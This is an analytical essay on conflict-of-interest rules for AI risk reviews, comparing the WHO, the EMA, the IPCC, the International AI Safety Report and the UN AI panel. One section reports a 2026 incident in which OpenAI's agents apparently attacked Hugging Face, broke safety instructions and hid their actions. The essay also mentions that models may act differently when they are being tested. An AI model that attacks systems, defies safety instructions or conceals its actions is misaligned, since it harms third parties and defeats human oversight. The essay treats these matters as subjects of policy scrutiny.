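*Donors with stakes in AI companies.* A grant can look independent of industry even when the foundation's founder made his money from an AI developer and still owns part of it. The candidate may not know about the stake, so it is fair to ask only for what she knows and let the convener check large donors. This is a weaker interest than a direct payment from the company, and shouldn't disqualify anyone by itself.

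### One expert under three systems

Suppose Dr Vogel, an invented computer security professor, applies to join a panel that will assess several AI systems, including the chatbot with the bioweapon filter. The WHO tells experts to give names, dates, subjects and amounts, so her entries might look like this:

| Subject | Entry |
|---|---|
| Employment | Professor at a public university since 2018 |
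| Consultancy | Advised the filter's developer on testing the filter; six months, ending 20 months ago; €15,000 |
| Shares and options | Option to buy 2,000 of the developer's shares at €40, as part of the fee; last known price €50; sale needs the developer's consent |
| Computing credits | €60,000 from the developer this year; about half of the laboratory's computing |
| Model access | Early access to the developer's models, which it can end at any time |
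| Agreements | Confidentiality about the tests she saw; no promise not to criticise |
| Job offers | No offers, applications or talks |
| Relatives | Brother is an engineer at the developer |
| Donors | €200,000 over two years from a foundation whose founder owns shares in a rival developer |

*European Medicines Agency.* If we treat the developer as a drug company and the filter as its product, the option would keep her off the panel, whatever it is worth. She could still give evidence as an "expert witness", but couldn't take part in the deliberations. If she gave up the option, she could join at once, because the agency doesn't restrict people for past financial interests. But she would have to stay out of discussions of the filter for another 16 months, until three years had passed since her consultancy. Her brother wouldn't count, because the agency's definition of close family leaves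 out siblings.

Under the WHO's rules, her option is well above the $5,000 threshold and her consultancy falls within the four-year window. Full participation would be too lenient, because the WHO recommends it mainly for minor interests. The most likely decision is partial exclusion, under which she could tell the panel what she knows about testing filters, then leave while the others reached a verdict. The report would disclose her interests. WHO staff could also exclude her completely if most of the work concerned this developer.

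*IPCC.* The consultancy has ended and probably wouldn't count, but the option, the credits and her brother's job are current interests. Since she can't sell without the developer's consent, the working group's leaders would probably ask her to recuse herself from the filter. The report would name her without telling readers about her interests or the recusal. If the IPCC thought her contribution unique, its committee could let her work on the filter despite the conflict, but it would then have to publish the conflict and its reasons for the exception.

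All three systems would probably bar her from taking part in the verdict on the filter. They differ on whether she could help with the rest of the report while she holds the option, and on what they would disclose to readers. The European Medicines Agency's treatment of the option seems right for an AI review, because the option's value depends on the developer's whole business, so a critical chapter on another subject could also reduce it. None of the three bodies asks directly about early access or a donor's shares.

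### Why telling people may not be enough

Readers who know about Dr Vogel's option will presumably discount what she says. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested that assumption in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, using jars of coins. Participants acting as estimators guessed how much money was in each jar and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw the jar from a distance for ten seconds, according to AcaWiki's page on the paper. Advisers could examine it closely and then suggest a figure.

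Decision Science News' *Honesty, No longer the best policy?* describes the experiment's three versions. In one, advisers earned more when the estimators guessed accurately. In another, advisers earned more when the estimators guessed high, and the estimators didn't know this. The last version had the same incentive, but the estimators knew about it.

Disclosure made matters worse because advisers exaggerated more once the estimators knew about the conflict, and the estimators didn't discount the biased advice enough. Cain and colleagues think the advisers exaggerated more because they felt that giving fair warning entitled them to, and because they expected the estimators to discount their advice and wanted to offset that.

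An invented example shows how this can leave people worse off. Suppose a jar contains €15. If the adviser's incentive is hidden, she suggests €18 and the estimator guesses €17. If it is disclosed, she suggests €22. The estimator then takes off €4 instead of €1 but guesses €18, which is further from the truth.

The same researchers examined the causes in four further studies, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). They found support for both explanations of the advisers' behaviour. They also found that showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side partly remedied the problem.

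In some other experiments, feedback, penalties or social norms reduced the harm. Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge this in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, but reasonably object that disclosure worked best in experiments that made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose. Cain is, however, defending his own earlier finding. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

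An evidence review differs from all of these experiments because a panel member has dozens of colleagues who can read the same studies and challenge her, while an estimator had only one adviser and a glimpse of a jar. A minister who reads only the finished report is in a position more like the estimator's.

The coin-jar experiments also tested disclosure as a warning to the person receiving advice. The European Medicines Agency, the WHO and the IPCC use declarations mainly to decide who may do what. The experiments are not evidence against that use, but they are a good reason not to let Dr Vogel write the verdict on the filter and disclose her option in a footnote. If the panel needs her opinion, it could use the 2011 remedy and have a member with no ties to the developer write a separate assessment before seeing hers.

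### What strict rules cost

Excluding experts with conflicts of interest is more reliable than warning readers about the conflicts, but it shrinks the pool of experts. When the European Medicines Agency revised its policy in 2015, its chief policy adviser, Noel Wathion, admitted that "an overly-rigid approach may limit the availability of expertise", according to Applied Clinical Trials. The agency has since tightened some of its rules. EFA, a federation of patients' groups, warned that the new rules could exclude patients because they had also advised companies on what patients need (EFA, 2025). EFPIA, which represents drug companies, feared that strict interpretations would worsen "significant workforce challenges", according to Citeline's *EMA's Conflict Of Interest Rules Must Not Limit Access To Experts*. EFPIA has an obvious interest in the matter, but the patients' complaint is harder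 to dismiss because few patients do this work.

The problem could be worse in AI, where many prominent researchers have received company funding. Banning experts with industry ties may also change the mix of expertise that remains. Suppose a convener has 200 qualified candidates, of whom 120 build or test AI systems and 80 study their social and legal effects. If 70% of the first group and 20% of the second have some tie to industry, a ban on all ties halves the pool, leaving 36 technical experts and 64 others, and reduces the technical share from 60% to 36%.

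A narrower rule, which bars only people who currently work for a developer or own its shares, does much less damage. If it excludes 20% of the technical experts and 5% of the others, 96 technical experts and 76 others remain, so technical experts still make up 56% of the pool. The 20% and 5% are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the effect for AI. The EU did fill its 60 places under a rule of this narrower kind.

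Excluding experts with industry ties can skew a panel's opinions as well as its skills. Some researchers have no ties because no company ever offered them any, but others refused company money because they already distrusted the companies. A panel of only people without ties might therefore be more hostile to companies than experts in general are. The IPCC deals with bias by balancing its author teams, and a convener can do the same without appointing company employees.

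Cooling-off periods involve a similar compromise, because former employees' knowledge goes out of date quickly. Under the European Medicines Agency's fairly mild rule, a former employee can usually join a committee as an ordinary member straight away, but for three years she can't chair one or take part in work on her old company's products. An AI panel could apply the same rule to former employees who have sold their shares, and invite them to answer questions about their old companies as specialists.

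The WHO also advises its staff to start with a large pool of experts, aim for a majority without declared conflicts, and make sure the chair has none. The convener of an AI risk review could do the same and publish how many candidates it turned down because of their interests, by discipline and region. Readers could then see if the rules had excluded nearly everyone who knew how to test a safety filter, and the convener could recruit more widely before the next edition.

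## How the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel handled companies and civil society

The *International AI Safety Report* asks companies and civil society organisations to comment on a draft and leaves the decisions to one scientist. The UN panel has company employees among its 40 members, but gives outside organisations no formal right to comment. Yoshua Bengio leads the report and co-chairs the panel, so the two are less independent of each other than they look.

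### Who writes

Yoshua Bengio chooses who writes the *International AI Safety Report* and decides its final text. He could, for example, publish a finding that a filter "usually blocks" bioweapon requests even if a developer, a rights group and several governments all objected to that wording.

This makes it clear who is responsible for the text, and a company can't weaken a sentence by winning over a committee. But it also means the chair's interests matter more than those of any single member of the UN panel. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists Bengio as a professor at the Université de Montréal and co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI safety. LawZero may find it easier to raise money when governments worry about AI, so he has a professional interest in the subject even without a tie to any company. Most leading researchers in the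 field have a similar interest, which is not evidence of bias.

The UN panel divides the same power among 40 people. In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly gave members three-year terms and asked the Secretary-General to look for "outstanding expertise", with a balance of regions and genders. It excluded UN employees and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. The limit on affiliation stops one company from dominating the panel but doesn't restrict companies as a group, so it would have allowed 20 companies to have two members each.

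The United Nations says its open call for panel members ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. It drew about 2,600 applications, or about 65 for each place. The UN therefore probably didn't need company employees to fill the panel, though outsiders don't know how many applicants were well qualified.

The table sorts the members by the first current post in their official biographies.

| Main employer | Members | Names |
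|---|---|---|
| University | 26 | Includes Bengio |
| Large US technology company | 4 | Girmaw Abebe Tadesse (Microsoft), Joëlle Barral (Google DeepMind), Maximilian Nickel (Meta), Silvio Savarese (Salesforce) |
| Other company | 2 | Román Orús (Multiverse Computing), Awa Bousso Dramé (CoastGIS) |
| Research institute or public body | 4 | Qinghua Lu (CSIRO), Leslie Teo (AI Singapore), Jian Wang (Zhejiang Lab), Andrei Neznamov (AI Research Institute) |
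| Non-profit | 1 | Bilal Mateen (PATH) |
| News organisation | 1 | Maria Ressa (Rappler) |
| None given | 2 | Carlos Coello Coello, Haitao Song |

The four members at large US companies match Oweke's count for the Council on Foreign Relations. A broader rule would also count Neznamov, who is also a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank, and Tuka Alhanai, whom the table counts under her university but who is a founding partner of an AI services firm. With these two and the two at smaller companies, the total would be eight. Three others founded or co-founded technology companies: Vukosi Marivate, Piotr Sankowski and Wang, who founded Alibaba Cloud. The biographies don't mention whether they still own shares. If they do, 11 of the 40 members have a financial stake in a company, though several of these companies are small and may have little to gain from the panel's conclusions.

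A rule against current employees of AI companies would have kept out the four members and probably Orús, whose company sells AI products. Four members out of 40 can't control a report that the whole panel has to support. But it matters who drafted which chapter, because the panel's first report has seven subject chapters. If nobody worked on more than one, each chapter had fewer than six members on average, and two company employees in the same group would be about a third of it.

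The panel also looks more American when its members are sorted by employer. Only two of the 40 are US nationals, but ten have a main employer based in the United States. The four employees of US companies count as Ethiopian, French, German and Italian, and six more members have their main jobs at American universities or are American themselves. The nationality limit has worked as written, but it spreads influence less than it might seem to.

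Ukraine publicly objected to one appointment. It abstained when the General Assembly appointed the panel, and its representative spoke of "a potential conflict of interest" over Neznamov, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The representative described Neznamov as managing a leading state-owned bank, which overstates his job. Neznamov's biography describes him as managing director of "Human-Centric AI" at the bank, Sberbank. He also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Ukraine had obvious political reasons to object to a Russian nominee, but the question would be fair about any country's state-owned company. Sberbank develops AI models, so its employees have much the same kind of stake as Google's.

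Civil society has fewer seats. The UN lists it among the members' backgrounds but doesn't say which members come from it. Only Mateen clearly has a main job in civil society, as chief AI officer of PATH, a global health non-profit. Ressa, the panel's other co-chair, campaigns for press freedom, but her organisation, Rappler, is a news company. Marivate co-founded two networks for African AI researchers, and Sonia Livingstone studies children's rights at a university. No member's biography lists a main job at a union, a consumer group or a digital rights group. Their absence would matter less if such groups had another way to reach the panel.

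### Who comments

Companies and civil society organisations are external reviewers of the consolidated draft of the *International AI Safety Report*. This is a sensible role for companies because they can correct mistakes about their own systems without having a say in the conclusions.

The consolidated draft comes rather late for civil society organisations to influence which subjects the report covers. By then, the second edition had already dropped bias, privacy, environmental impact and copyright, subjects many of them work on. A rights group could improve a sentence about cyberattacks but had little chance of restoring a chapter on biased hiring software.

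The UN panel has no equivalent role. The General Assembly let it "consult informally with external experts" and set up working groups. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed separate advisory councils for industry and civil society, but the General Assembly's resolution doesn't mention any. In its preliminary report, the panel promised "structured consultations" and promised to take account of the Global Dialogue, the UN conference where companies and civil society organisations can speak.

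The one advantage of informal consultation is speed. A panel member can phone an engineer and ask how a filter works. But nobody else knows that the call took place, and a large company is easier to phone than an association of content moderators. If the panel consults only informally, it could hear far more from companies than a formal process would allow. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that in September, Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged experts "from frontier AI labs and AI safety institutes" to engage further with the panel. That could bring in useful knowledge, but it also makes it more urgent to record who told the panel what.

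Tucker and colleagues, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, want the panel to publish the evidence it receives, its replies to experts' comments, summaries of its meetings and records of its deliberations. The first two seem clearly worthwhile. Publishing the deliberations is more doubtful, because members may be less willing to change their minds, or to criticise a company that funds their field, if everything they say is on the record. Publishing a list of contacts with companies and campaigners instead would give readers most of the benefit.

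### Who pays and who runs the office

The *International AI Safety Report* depends on the UK government, which provides its secretariat. Having one sponsor is simple, and readers know which government might have influenced the report.

The UN panel depends on more donors, partly because the General Assembly gave it no new money. In its resolution, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions for the rest. The preliminary report names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund that came from the fortune of eBay's founder. None of them develops advanced AI models, which is a point in the panel's favour because the resolution would have allowed an AI company to donate.

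Tucker and colleagues object that the panel published no amounts or conditions for donations, and didn't distinguish between money and in-kind help. They are right that donors' names alone are of limited use, since losing a donor that had paid half the costs might end the work. The General Assembly asked for "voluntary contributions that are made public", which suggests it wanted people to know both who gave and what they gave.

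They recommend pooling the donations so that no government's money pays for a particular piece of work. Pooling would help, but with only four donors the panel would still notice if one left. There should also be more openness about the mix of donors and members. For example, Yutaka Matsuo, a panel member, chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Japan is a donor. Nothing suggests a connection, and publishing the terms of Japan's contribution would make the idea easier to dismiss.

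The critics disclose interests of their own. Virginia Dignum, one of the five, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. She also sent the UN a proposal for the panel's design in 2025, and the UN did not set up the independent ethics committee she suggested. Their article appeared in Tech Policy Press, which has received grants from the Omidyar Network. None of this weakens their arguments, and the publisher was apparently willing to print criticism of a body that the network also funds.

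Governments also disagreed about who should run the panel's secretariat. Oweke recalls that they didn't want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to do it. They preferred a group of UN agencies, and the resolution refers to such a group. The Office nevertheless coordinates the secretariat, which includes staff from the ITU and UNESCO. According to the United Nations, the secretariat gives logistical, administrative and "other substantive support as requested by the Panel" and doesn't direct the science. Oweke says governments wanted only administrative and logistical help.

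Tucker and colleagues want a clear separation between the panel and the office, because the office has its own policy mandate. The UN has partly separated them, since those who help with drafting answer to the panel on content. But the office could still have a lot of influence by preparing the papers for the panel's 40 busy members, who mostly meet online.

Governments also keep some power over the panel, because the UN General Assembly can decide whether it should continue in a review during the session that opens in autumn 2027. The panel's next annual report to governments is due before then, at the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

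### What evidence gets in

Both reviews draw on existing research and include no tests of their own. The *International AI Safety Report* relies on published sources, so anyone can look them up, but companies still decide what to publish.

In its preliminary report, published in July, the UN panel warned that safety evaluation methodologies are "currently designed largely by the companies being evaluated". It added that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share, so assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill". The panel called for independent testing of the kind that drugs and aircraft go through.

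The UN panel's report cites only the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* for this warning, and its reference list includes that edition twice, as numbers 10 and 21. The warning is well founded, but the two reports are not independent sources for it.

Tucker and colleagues accuse the panel of ignoring its own warning, arguing that its claims about what AI can do "rest heavily on developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence". The reference list, which has more than 380 entries, partly supports this. Among the first 103, six are documents that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind published, and at least two more are papers by OpenAI's and Anthropic's own researchers. That is a small share, about 8%, but how the panel uses these sources matters more than how many there are.

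Some of the panel's uses of company sources are harmless. It cites four of the six documents when it writes that leading developers restrict models that exceed risk thresholds the developers have set themselves, and a company's policy is the best source for what the policy is. The panel also reasonably cites a paper by Anthropic's researchers as an example of how developers can study the way people use AI without exposing individual users.

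The panel's claims have weaker support when it uses a company's account as evidence about the world. For instance, it warns that models anyone can download may reach "dangerous capabilities that could threaten national infrastructure". Its sources are Anthropic's announcement of Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, and a blog post by Mozilla staff about using that model to make the Firefox browser more secure. The panel doesn't say in that sentence that one source developed the model and the other had worked with it.

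*Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, makes a similar complaint about the report's box on dangerous cyber capabilities. According to the blog, the box's claims about Mythos rest on the same two sources and a technical report by Anthropic, and the Mozilla author's organisation took part in Glasswing. The blog calls this a closed circle of self-interested documents.

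That is a reasonable description of the two Anthropic documents, but it is too harsh on Mozilla. Its engineers can check for themselves whether a flaw in their own browser is real, though not how the model would do against a power station. The blog also claims that the panel's evidence stops at 7 April, when Anthropic announced the programme, although the Mozilla post is from May.

The panel could have dealt with most of this by briefly saying who made each claim. For example, it could have written that Anthropic reports dangerous cyber capabilities in its own model, and that Mozilla has described using the model to find weaknesses in Firefox.

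The critics' two examples of developer evidence are less convincing. One is the estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. It seems to come from METR, which is an outside evaluator. The other is test scores. The report gives three:

| Test | Rise in the best score | Source in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% to 45% in 16 months | Scale AI |
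| GPQA Diamond | 36% in 2023 to around 95% | Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath | 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026 | Epoch AI |

Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, and Scale AI sells data and testing to developers. Neither makes the leading models, so the vaguer phrase "developer-adjacent" fits better than "developer-produced". But the report's chart plots the "best published score" without showing who ran each test, so readers cannot distinguish a company's own measurements from an outsider's from the chart alone.

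On the following pages, the panel explains that a model may have memorised the answers to a test and may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. It doesn't discuss how far this applies to the three scores it just reported. Tucker and colleagues therefore seem right that the panel should explain how it corrects for weak evidence, even if they exaggerate how much of its evidence comes from developers.

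### Which harms get attention

A second criticism, from Tucker and colleagues, is that the report puts advanced AI and catastrophic risk first and covers the harms that existing systems do to many people in much less depth. They point out that these priorities resemble the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. They don't question those members' integrity, but they want to know how the panel chose and ranked its subjects.

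The table of contents only partly supports them. The chapter on human rights, information and democracy and the one on personal wellbeing and child safety together take up about five pages, compared with about four for AI science and about three for security, systems and the environment. The summary of risks begins with AI-generated child abuse images, fake sexual images and chatbots that reinforce users' delusions before turning to possible catastrophes. The economy does get little space, with a chapter of about one page, although other parts of the report also discuss jobs.

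Page counts are a crude measure, and the UN's own web page for the report supports the critics' view of its emphasis. According to that page, the report's central warning is that safeguards are failing to keep pace with AI's capabilities. But for a group that works on children's rights or languages that AI handles badly, the UN report is more useful than the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which deliberately left out much of this material. The panel also plans briefs on child safety and the environment.

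The panel's scope is broad, but the General Assembly limited it to non-military AI. The panel concluded that its mandate excludes malicious uses of chemical and biological technology where they concern the military. A chapter on the bioweapon filter could cover a lone terrorist but perhaps not a state's weapons programme. The two would be hard to separate, since the same filter has to stop both.

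Tucker and colleagues also fault the panel for dwelling on the weaknesses of new governance schemes when it could have built on laws already in force, such as the EU AI Act. They fear this could encourage governments to intervene at their own discretion. Their example is a US order in June 2026 that made Anthropic disable two models worldwide for 18 days. The order came before the panel's report, so the report can't have caused it. The panel's point that there is little evidence on whether governance schemes work also seems fair.

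### A brief about an OpenAI incident

On 21 September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The panel announced it in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) as an "advance unedited version", released while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. Oweke notes that such briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

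The brief is a good test of how the panel uses evidence held by companies, because nearly all the records of the attack belonged to OpenAI. According to dpa-AFX, the brief's main figures are around 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR had published the same figures on 26 August, so the panel probably relied on METR's investigation and finished its own work in under four weeks. If so, the limits of that investigation also apply to the brief.

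The panel offers two readings of the incident. The first, which the records support well, is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are falling behind capabilities. The second, which the panel calls the graver concern, is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. The records show agents hiding things, but METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the incident is weaker evidence about training methods than about security.

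The panel also drew on wider research about agents that pursue the wrong goals, and that research may well justify its concern. It distinguished what had happened from what might happen, and didn't predict a severe loss of control. The press release makes stronger claims in places. One is that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a lot to conclude from one incident, even with other research behind it.

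The members from technology companies had complicated interests. Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI, while Google and Meta compete with it. An investor's employee might prefer to blame a security lapse that OpenAI can fix. A competitor's employee might welcome criticism of OpenAI, but not of the training methods that all the companies use. The press release mentions no recusals.

The panel published the more damaging interpretation anyway. This is weak evidence that the four did not soften its conclusions, because nobody outside the panel has seen the earlier drafts. The IPCC similarly kept its warnings about fossil fuels despite having two authors from oil companies.

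### What members declare

When the UN General Assembly appointed the panel, Euronews (2026) quoted Guterres as promising "rigorous, independent scientific insight". As a safeguard, paragraph 2 of the General Assembly's resolution requires every candidate to give "full disclosure of all conflicts of interest", whether financial, professional or personal, with the nomination, and to keep disclosing them after appointment.

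The duty is broad and continuous, but the resolution doesn't specify who judges a declaration, what should follow from one, or whether the public can see it. The same resolution requires donors' contributions to be public, so governments evidently could have required declarations to be public too.

At the IPCC and IPBES, a meeting of all member governments writes the detailed rules. Oweke explains that governments couldn't agree on such rules for the AI panel, so they left the task to its leadership, the two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs. This protects the panel from governments, but it also means that members will decide how strictly to treat their own interests, including whether their colleague from Microsoft should leave the room when they discuss OpenAI.

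Tucker and colleagues point out that the preliminary report did not include any declarations of members' interests. They want the panel to publish these in full and to have a standing committee with rules on recusal, but they add that the lack of openness is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. The IPCC also keeps its forms confidential, but it has a written policy and a committee to apply it.

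On 25 September 2026, four days after the brief on OpenAI, the British news outlet Byline Times published an investigation into the panel, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026). It alleges that the panel has "close ties to donors who financed the AI giants they have assessed". According to the headline, the companies are OpenAI and Anthropic, and the UN has acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. No other news outlet seems to have independently confirmed the findings.

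Official documents show the members' jobs, the names of the four donors and the absence of declarations from the July report. The allegation of ties to people who financed OpenAI and Anthropic comes from Byline Times. Byline Times doesn't claim in its headline that these ties affected the panel's conclusions, which would be a further inference.

The "ties" in the headline could range from a shared investment in Anthropic to a much weaker link, such as a research grant from a foundation whose founder owns shares in the company. "Conflicts" is also ambiguous. The UN may have acknowledged only that some members have interests to declare, which the resolution expects and which would be true of nearly any panel of experts. An admission that it had failed to manage those interests would be much more serious.

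It also isn't obvious which way such a tie would push someone. A person who profits from OpenAI is unlikely to have wanted the September brief. But some early investors in AI companies also fund research into the dangers of AI, and they might welcome a report that takes those dangers seriously. The panel could have answered most of these questions in advance by publishing the members' declarations. Without them, readers have to choose whether to trust the UN or a newspaper.

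The *International AI Safety Report* has drawn less of this kind of attention, perhaps because no company employees have a vote on it. The same questions apply to its writers, especially its chair, because he can settle any dispute over the text.

### How disagreement appears

If a government's nominee still objects at the end, the *International AI Safety Report* can print the objection, as the interim edition did for Ireland's nominee. This shows readers who objected and to what, without requiring changes to the report. Companies and rights groups that lose an argument over the wording don't have this option and have to make their case elsewhere.

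The UN panel described its mandate as documenting "consensus and disagreements", but it shows little sign of disagreement among its own members. Its preliminary report represents a "broad consensus", with a disclaimer that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Tucker and colleagues misquote this slightly as "no member endorses every point", which is stronger. Their main objection still holds, because readers learn that some members may disagree, but not who, about what or why.

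They also think the panel plays down disputes in the research, for example in a passage on jobs. The United Nations report cites one study that found US employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others. A Danish study found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel treats the difference as evidence that the same technology can have different effects in countries with different institutions.

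That may be true, but there are other explanations. The US figure is for young workers, and the Danish one might hide a similar fall among the young if older workers gained. The studies may also have measured exposure to AI differently. Economists on a panel might have favoured different explanations, but the report presents only one, which sounds like agreement.

Tucker and colleagues suggest that the panel should set out the competing views and state how confident it is in each. It would also help to let any member add a short signed note, as government nominees can in the International AI Safety Report. With 40 members, the panel might need to limit each note to, say, 200 words. If the members from technology companies objected to a finding about training methods, readers could see from a note exactly what they disputed, which would be better than having those members negotiate vaguer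 wording in private.

### The two reviews compared

In the table, "not established" marks points on which there is no reliable answer.

| Question | *International AI Safety Report* | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes? | Experts whom the chair appoints | 40 members whom the General Assembly appoints |
| Who settles the text? | The chair | The members, by broad consensus |
| What part do companies play? | They comment on a draft | Four members work for large US technology companies and two for smaller firms; others have further company ties |
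| What part does civil society play? | It comments on a draft | One member works mainly for a non-profit; informal consultation |
| Did outside comments change the text? | Not established | Not established |
| Who pays? | The UK government provides the secretariat; any other funding not established | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund; amounts and conditions not established |
| What evidence is allowed? | Published sources, with or without peer review | Existing research, including developers' own documents |
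| Do readers see which evidence comes from developers? | Not established | Not always; some is identifiable only from the reference list |
| How do members declare interests? | Not established | To the UN, at nomination and afterwards; no declarations in the July report |
| Who judges those interests? | Not established | Left to the panel's leadership; any rules since then not established |
| Do members have ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic? | Not established | Alleged by Byline Times; nature and size of the ties not established |
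| How does disagreement appear? | Government nominees can have objections printed | A general disclaimer, without names or reasons |
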